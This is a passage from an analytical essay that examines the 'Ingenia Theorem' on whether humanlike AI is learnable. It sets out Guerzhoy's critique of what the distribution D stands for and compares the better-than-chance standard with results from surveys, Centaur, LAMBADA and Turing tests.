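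Fortnow also considers models that can quickly calculate the probability they give to any string, trained on the unpredictable output of a pseudorandom generator. He proves that if such a model fits the data at least as well as pure coin tossing does, it must be almost exactly coin tossing. If the model's probabilities were systematically higher for the generator's strings than for strings of coin tosses, they could be used as a fast test to distinguish the two, which is impossible by assumption. The model must therefore fit coin tosses about as well as coin tossing itself does, and only something very close to coin tossing can.

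For a source like Anna's secret bits, this means that the best any fast learner can do is guess at random, as a sensible stranger would. The low bar would count that as a failure. Finding the closest possible fit is a different problem, and Fortnow points out that no efficient learner can solve it in general if *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In his example of a cipher, the best model of pairs of encrypted and original text contains the key, so a learner that could always find that model would break the cipher.

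### Agreeing as much as people agree with each other

Another possibility is to require a program to agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. Two people who greet independently in the 7-to-3 proportion give the same reply with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The program that always says "hello" fails, with 30% agreement, and the one that mixes its replies 7 to 3 passes, with 58%.

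The program that always gives the usual reply agrees with people 70% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other. Always giving the usual reply is the best way to agree with a varied group, but hardly anyone does so. The standard therefore tests whether a program's replies are as predictable as another person's, and it can pass programs that lack human variety.

A standard based on how often people agree with each other has the advantage of adjusting to the subject. Two people asked whether 17 is prime nearly always agree, so a program has to be right nearly always too. Two people who throw dice for a number between 0 and 999 agree one time in a thousand, and a program that picks a number at random matches them just as often. A program doesn't have to predict bits that someone has encrypted, because other people can't predict them either.

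A hardness result for a standard based on how much people agree with each other would be more informative about people than the 2024 theorem, because it could not rest on tasks where people themselves do no better than chance. It would also be harder to prove. The standard is meaningless for data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which no group of people produced, and a proof would have to describe how much people agree in situations of every size. Where they always agree, the standard requires a score of 100%, and an engineer could again answer that a lower score is enough.

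### Being right on every input

The most demanding standard comes from György and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that AI systems will reason reliably only if researchers aim for *exact learning*, a concept from Dana Angluin's 1988 work. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss over a distribution of inputs, whereas exact learning minimises the loss on the input where the program does worst. If every unsuitable behaviour has a loss of 1 and every suitable one has a loss of 0, a program succeeds only if its behaviour is suitable in all situations.

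Three of the greeting programs pass this test, including the one that always says "hello". But a program that answers one particular greeting with a telephone number fails, even if that greeting occurs once in a billion situations. A mistake that rare would barely change an average.

The better-than-chance standard is closer to exact learning than it looks. If one program beats 50% on *every* mixture of yes-or-no questions, it must do so even when the mixture is a single question repeated. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question must then answer every question correctly. György and colleagues state the general version, that exact learning amounts to doing well however the inputs are distributed. In distribution-free learning, the method may return a different program for each distribution, so beating chance on each one does not require a perfect program.

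The demand for exactness suits tasks with clear rules, such as working out shipping costs or applying tax law. György and colleagues concede that good performance on all new data is impossible in general when only data define the solution, as in recognising speech or images. Most human behaviour, such as answering a greeting, is also defined by examples and not by a set of rules.

Perfect accuracy would not make a program more humanlike, since people make mistakes. Turing expected that a machine in the imitation game would have to make deliberate arithmetic errors, because a judge would otherwise recognise it by its accuracy. The right answer always belongs to B_s, so neither the better-than-chance standard nor exact learning would penalise a program that never makes a mistake.

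A proof that exact learning is intractable would therefore mean less for the prospects of humanlike AI than the 2024 theorem does. György and colleagues prove a related result for a simple family of rules, which add up weighted yes-or-no inputs and compare the total with a threshold. They show that learning such a rule exactly from random examples takes an impractically large number of examples unless the learner and the distribution of examples closely suit the task. They recommend designing learning methods differently, rather than concluding that exactness is impossible. For example, Angluin's method learns a finite-state machine by asking questions, and the machine it ends with is right on every input.

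## Whether the standard says anything about human behaviour and existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues apply the Ingenia Theorem to existing AI systems. They argue that engineers produce these systems either with a tractable procedure or by cutting short a procedure that would take far too long to finish. Because neither method can solve an intractable problem, they conclude that the systems must make many errors and "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem".

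Taken literally, this means that today's chatbots are barely more likely to do what a person might do than a program that picks its behaviours at random. The authors acknowledge that this may seem to contradict people's experience with AI, and they attribute that experience to lax testing.

The theorem implies only that any given fast method fails with some source of examples. That source need not be human behaviour, so the claim does not follow. Similarly, exam timetabling is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, every fast timetabling program fails for some possible schools, but a school that uses one may still get a timetable without clashes.

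Van Rooij and colleagues also write that AI, however much it improves, will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". That can be true even of a very accurate program. If situations are encoded in 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. If all are equally common, a program that behaves suitably in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸. At the same accuracy, that number doubles with each extra bit.

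### Two meanings of D

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto traces the mistake to the meaning of D. He released his critique in 2024, and it appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. As Guerzhoy reads the informal problem, D is the source of human behaviour, but the formal proof allows D to be any *polynomial-time sampleable* distribution, which means any source whose examples a fast program could generate.

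The reduction works only with the second meaning. Suppose a method learns quickly only from human behaviour. Given the data of Perfect-vs-Chance, it may return a useless program even in the perfect case, so a bad test result no longer shows that the data were unpredictable. The method therefore does not help solve Hirahara's problem, and its existence would not contradict any proven result.

Guerzhoy concludes that the result proved is not the one claimed. If D can be any sampleable source, the proof works, but "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for a general problem of learning functions from examples, which computer scientists already knew to be hard. If D is human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has shown that the problem is hard. Real engineers need to succeed only with human behaviour, so the premise that Ingenia's task is in no respect harder than theirs is false.

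The proof uses only sampleable sources, whose output a fast program can generate, rather than completely arbitrary ones, but this restriction excludes very little. Guerzhoy reports that the paper, and van Rooij in a post on X, imply that it is significant. Fortnow describes sampleable distributions as a far wider range than computable ones, for which a fast program can calculate how probable each string is. A cipher with a secret key is a sampleable source, because a program containing the key can produce encrypted messages quickly. A program that prints strings of letters no person would write is also a sampleable source.

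### Labelling photographs and judging brightness

To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to labelling photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, which computers can do. Every step stays the same if "image recognition in ImageNet" replaces humanlike AI, because the proof assumes nothing about D except that it is sampleable. It would then follow that no fast method can learn to label ImageNet.

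Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had already trained a network to label photographs better than chance in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they reported that its first choice of label was right for 62.5% of the test photographs in one version of the ImageNet competition. Chance level was 0.1%, because each photograph had one right answer among 1,000 labels, so the network beat chance by more than 62 percentage points. A program that gave every photograph the same label would do no better than chance, because the test contained the same number of photographs from each category. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the network as an example of how large AI models can be.

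Guerzhoy infers that at least one of three things is true: the formal problem doesn't capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof has a flaw, or engineers labelled ImageNet even though the task is intractable. He calls the last a remote theoretical possibility. It can't be dismissed outright, because intractability concerns how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, and the competition had a fixed number of categories and pictures of limited size.

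His other example, judging whether a picture's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 is below or above 128, closes this gap. With two possible answers, chance level is 50%. A learning method can compute the average brightness of each example and put a cut-off between the brightest picture labelled "dark" and the darkest one labelled "light". After 1,000 examples, the cut-off will misjudge at most about 0.2% of new pictures on average. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the task is tractable at every size. If the proof showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would also show the same of learning to judge brightness, which is false.

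The ImageNet example also involves human behaviour, although the argument does not require it to. Workers looked at candidate photographs and confirmed which ones showed a given object. Each photograph is thus a situation and its label records a human judgement, so the network learned to match one narrow kind of human behaviour far better than chance.

### Looking for human behaviour that is hard to learn

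The brightness method succeeds because its designer knew what to measure. Computer scientists call such a built-in leaning towards certain answers an *inductive bias*. The 2012 network had one too, since its design made it look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is better than all others when the problem can be anything, but one method can be much better than another for a particular problem. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about humanlike AI would have to address the possibility that some inductive bias suits human behaviour. He admits that nobody knows of a bias good enough for AGI and that perhaps nobody ever will.

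One might try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains hard problems. People can follow instructions, so a patient person could compute a cryptographic *hash function*, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to reverse it, and no learner is likely to predict the results from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this approach, partly because people have small working memories and would do such a calculation on paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include these notes, and the problem becomes unnatural if somebody has removed them. He adds that the procedures people follow may all exist already as computer code, which the training data could contain. He thinks a repair would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

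The better-than-chance standard makes such a repair much harder than a high standard would. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, one of them right, and a program is perfect in easy situations and guesses in hard ones. Its score falls below 99% if hard situations make up more than 2% of the total, but it falls below 51% only if they make up more than 98%, so a few hash calculations would not be enough. A proof that human behaviour itself cannot be learned even to the low standard would have to show that people's behaviour is unpredictable in almost all situations.

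The low bar strengthens the theorem, but it also makes it easier to show that a particular source is an exception. A program that replies suitably to 20 of 40 greetings, where chance level is 25%, has done what random guessing would achieve less than once in a thousand attempts. Showing with similar confidence that a program is right at least 99% of the time would take about 700 greetings without a mistake.

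### How existing systems score

Few researchers ask whether an AI system matches people better than a blind guesser would, since they usually assume it does. But several of their results can be compared with chance.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as that person would. The model matched the person's answer about 69% of the time. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would be right about 27% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the participants gave the same answers 81% of the time. The model was therefore 42 points above chance and 12 points below the rate at which participants repeated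 their answers.

Marcel Binz and colleagues describe a more general model of human choices, Centaur, in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They took an existing language model and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. For people whose records it had not seen, the average negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave to their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Because e^(−0.44) is 0.64, a program choosing at random with Centaur's probabilities would make the same choice as the person at least 64% of the time on average. Blind guessing would match the person 50% of the time with two options and less often with more.

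The chance level is much lower in a language test called LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. The test includes only passages whose last word people could guess after reading the whole text. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 predicted the word correctly 76% of the time without any worked examples. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would be right once in 50,000 attempts. The program that always outputs "the" would hardly do better, since passages don't end with "the".

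All these figures measure prediction, a harder test than resemblance, which is all that the formula requires when several behaviours are appropriate.

The Turing test comes closer to measuring resemblance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges hold two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then say which was the person. When told to play a particular kind of person, GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, convinced the judges it was the human 73% of the time, but only 36% of the time without a role to play. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, convinced them 23% of the time. Judges would recognise a program from its first sentence if its replies were suitable no more often than a random string of words.

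### Where systems and people diverge

Van Rooij and colleagues expect rigorous tests to expose differences between AI systems and people, and many tests have. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer political questions as people with given characteristics would. Its average answers were close to those in a large American election survey. But its answers varied less than real people's, and nearly half of the estimated links between people's characteristics and their opinions differed significantly from those in the real data. A psychologist who used ChatGPT in place of participants could reach seriously wrong conclusions, even though its answers were better than random ones.

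Centaur has had similar criticism. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that it predicts people's choices well, but find that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from what people do. Errors that would not matter in predicting one choice can accumulate when each choice builds on the program's own earlier ones.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people manage about seven. If nobody can repeat 256 digits after one hearing, a perfect repetition is not an appropriate behaviour under the better-than-chance standard, and Centaur scores zero in that situation. But such situations are so rare in ordinary life that they would barely change its overall score.

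Van Rooij and colleagues cite one study that bears directly on the better-than-chance standard. In *Testing AI on Language Comprehension Tasks Reveals Insensitivity to Underlying Meaning* (2024), Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked seven language models and 400 people the same simple questions about short texts. Taken together, the models answered at chance accuracy. This is evidence that they failed on that kind of question, but a program that guesses there can still meet the standard if it replies sensibly elsewhere. The models also date from around 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

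Van Rooij and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argues that new abilities often seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the measure the researcher chose. Part of the evidence is that small models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance when tested on enough problems. This undermines claims of sudden leaps, but it does not support the claim that AI systems fail to beat chance, and if anything it is evidence against it.

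### Whether the authors have replied

Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Van Rooij and Guest restated their position for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind, and against trying to automate cognitive science. They present the theorem as an established result and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. They do not discuss whether the proof applies to human behaviour in particular.

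Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* does not mention the better-than-chance standard. In it, van Rooij says that however much companies spend on training, AI systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. This claim is much weaker than the 2024 one, because a program that matches people 60% of the time where chance level is 50% is not close to human but easily meets the better-than-chance standard.

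The 2024 paper and the restatement contain material for replies about the data, the size of the situations and the breadth of human abilities.

### The data are not human behaviour itself

The quality of the training data matters only for producing the program. If a program trained on poor data matches what real people do better than chance, the poor data make the match more surprising but don't change the fact that it occurred. So although a defender could object that real engineers have no clean samples from D, this doesn't mean that their success shows nothing about D.

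The choice of test situations is a more serious problem, because surveys and laboratory experiments cover only a small part of life. Suppose a test covers 1% of all situations, and a program scores 62.5% on it, as the ImageNet network did, with a chance level of 0.1%. Even if the program never behaves suitably in the other 99%, its overall score is 0.625%, about six times chance level. When there are many possible behaviours, failing elsewhere can cost a program very little of its advantage over chance, because blind guessing rarely succeeds there.

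This argument fails when there are only two possible behaviours. A program could beat chance by ten points in the laboratory, do worse than chance everywhere else, and score below 50% overall. The survey and Centaur results therefore show less about human behaviour as a whole than the LAMBADA results do.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that anyone who finds an AI very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. This may be good advice for researchers who want to know whether a program is indistinguishable from people. But finding a difference does not reduce the program's score to chance level, because a program that can always be told apart from people may still match most of their behaviour.

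### Success in small situations

The authors exempt trivially simple situations from their claim, so they could say that existing successes occur at small n. But the situations are already large when measured in raw bits. The 2012 network received colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each of which has about 1.2 million bits.

The paper explains n as a count of relevant information only, and a defender could reasonably say that most of the bits in a photograph are irrelevant. But the paper doesn't measure how much relevant information a photograph or a conversation contains, so it gives no way to tell whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as small.

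The standard concerns performance as situations grow without limit, so a score at one size cannot show whether a system meets or fails it. This also limits the paper's claim about existing systems, which would need evidence that their advantage over chance becomes negligible as situations become more complex.

It is also unclear what human behaviour is at very large n. A person who lives for eighty years is awake for about 1.7 billion seconds and can take in a limited amount in each. Nobody has ever responded to a situation too long to take in over a lifetime, so there are no human responses to match. Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably idealise here, since they describe people as able in principle to compute anything computable with pen and paper. Such an idealised person could respond to situations of any length, but nobody can collect examples of those responses.

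### Breadth and single capacities

Human thinking is *domain-general*: people can apply any of their knowledge to any kind of problem, whereas a chess program cannot wash dishes. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest argue that existing systems, which engineers built in limited time, cannot realistically have this breadth. On that view, matching people's survey answers or picture labels is not evidence that a system has it.

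The better-than-chance standard does not test for breadth, because it averages over situations. Suppose 1% of situations are chess positions, and a program always plays a suitable move in those and picks at random everywhere else. If chance level is low, the program beats it by almost one percentage point. A program that can only play chess therefore counts as "non-negligibly better than chance" at human behaviour in general.

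If the standard instead required a program to beat chance in every domain separately, the result would depend on how finely behaviour is divided into domains. If conversation is one domain, current chatbots probably pass there. If every kind of question about every kind of text is its own domain, they would fail on the questions where Dentella and colleagues found chance-level answers. As the domains shrink towards single situations, the requirement approaches being right about everything, so it would no longer be a low bar or a concession to engineers.

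Van Rooij and colleagues also extend their claim to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that these are already domain-general and that people can use them in an unlimited range of situations. But an unlimited range does not make a task hard to learn. Judging the brightness of a picture is easy, for example, even though pictures can be any size and show anything. Perception and language are far more complicated, but the argument needs a reason why they are intractable other than the number of possible situations.

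They also reject modelling the mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably build an approximate model of each capacity and tractably combine the models, they could tractably model all of cognition, which the authors believe they have proved impossible. This reasoning relies on the theorem being about human cognition, which Guerzhoy disputes. Meeting the better-than-chance standard also doesn't require combining models, because one good model of one common capacity is enough, as long as the program can recognise when to use it.

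### The choice this leaves

Defenders of the claim about existing systems have to decide what D stands for. If it stands for human behaviour, the standard is so low that engineers may already have met it. Results on surveys, experiments and predicting the last words of passages are tens of points above chance, and even a program that always stays silent would pass if the list of behaviours were long enough. But nobody can prove that engineers have met the standard, because nobody has defined human behaviour at every size. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and notes that nobody has proved it inevitable either.

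If D can be any source that can be sampled, the theorem holds, given the assumption behind its proof, and the better-than-chance standard serves its intended purpose. But engineers who train a system on human behaviour don't need a method that also learns from ciphers and scrambled data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such a system to fail.

A stricter standard would not be enough to support the claim. Existing systems fail stricter tests, such as tests of whether they vary as much as people do or forget what people forget, but later systems may not. Showing that every future system must fail in the same way would require a proof about human behaviour under that standard, which the Ingenia Theorem does not provide.
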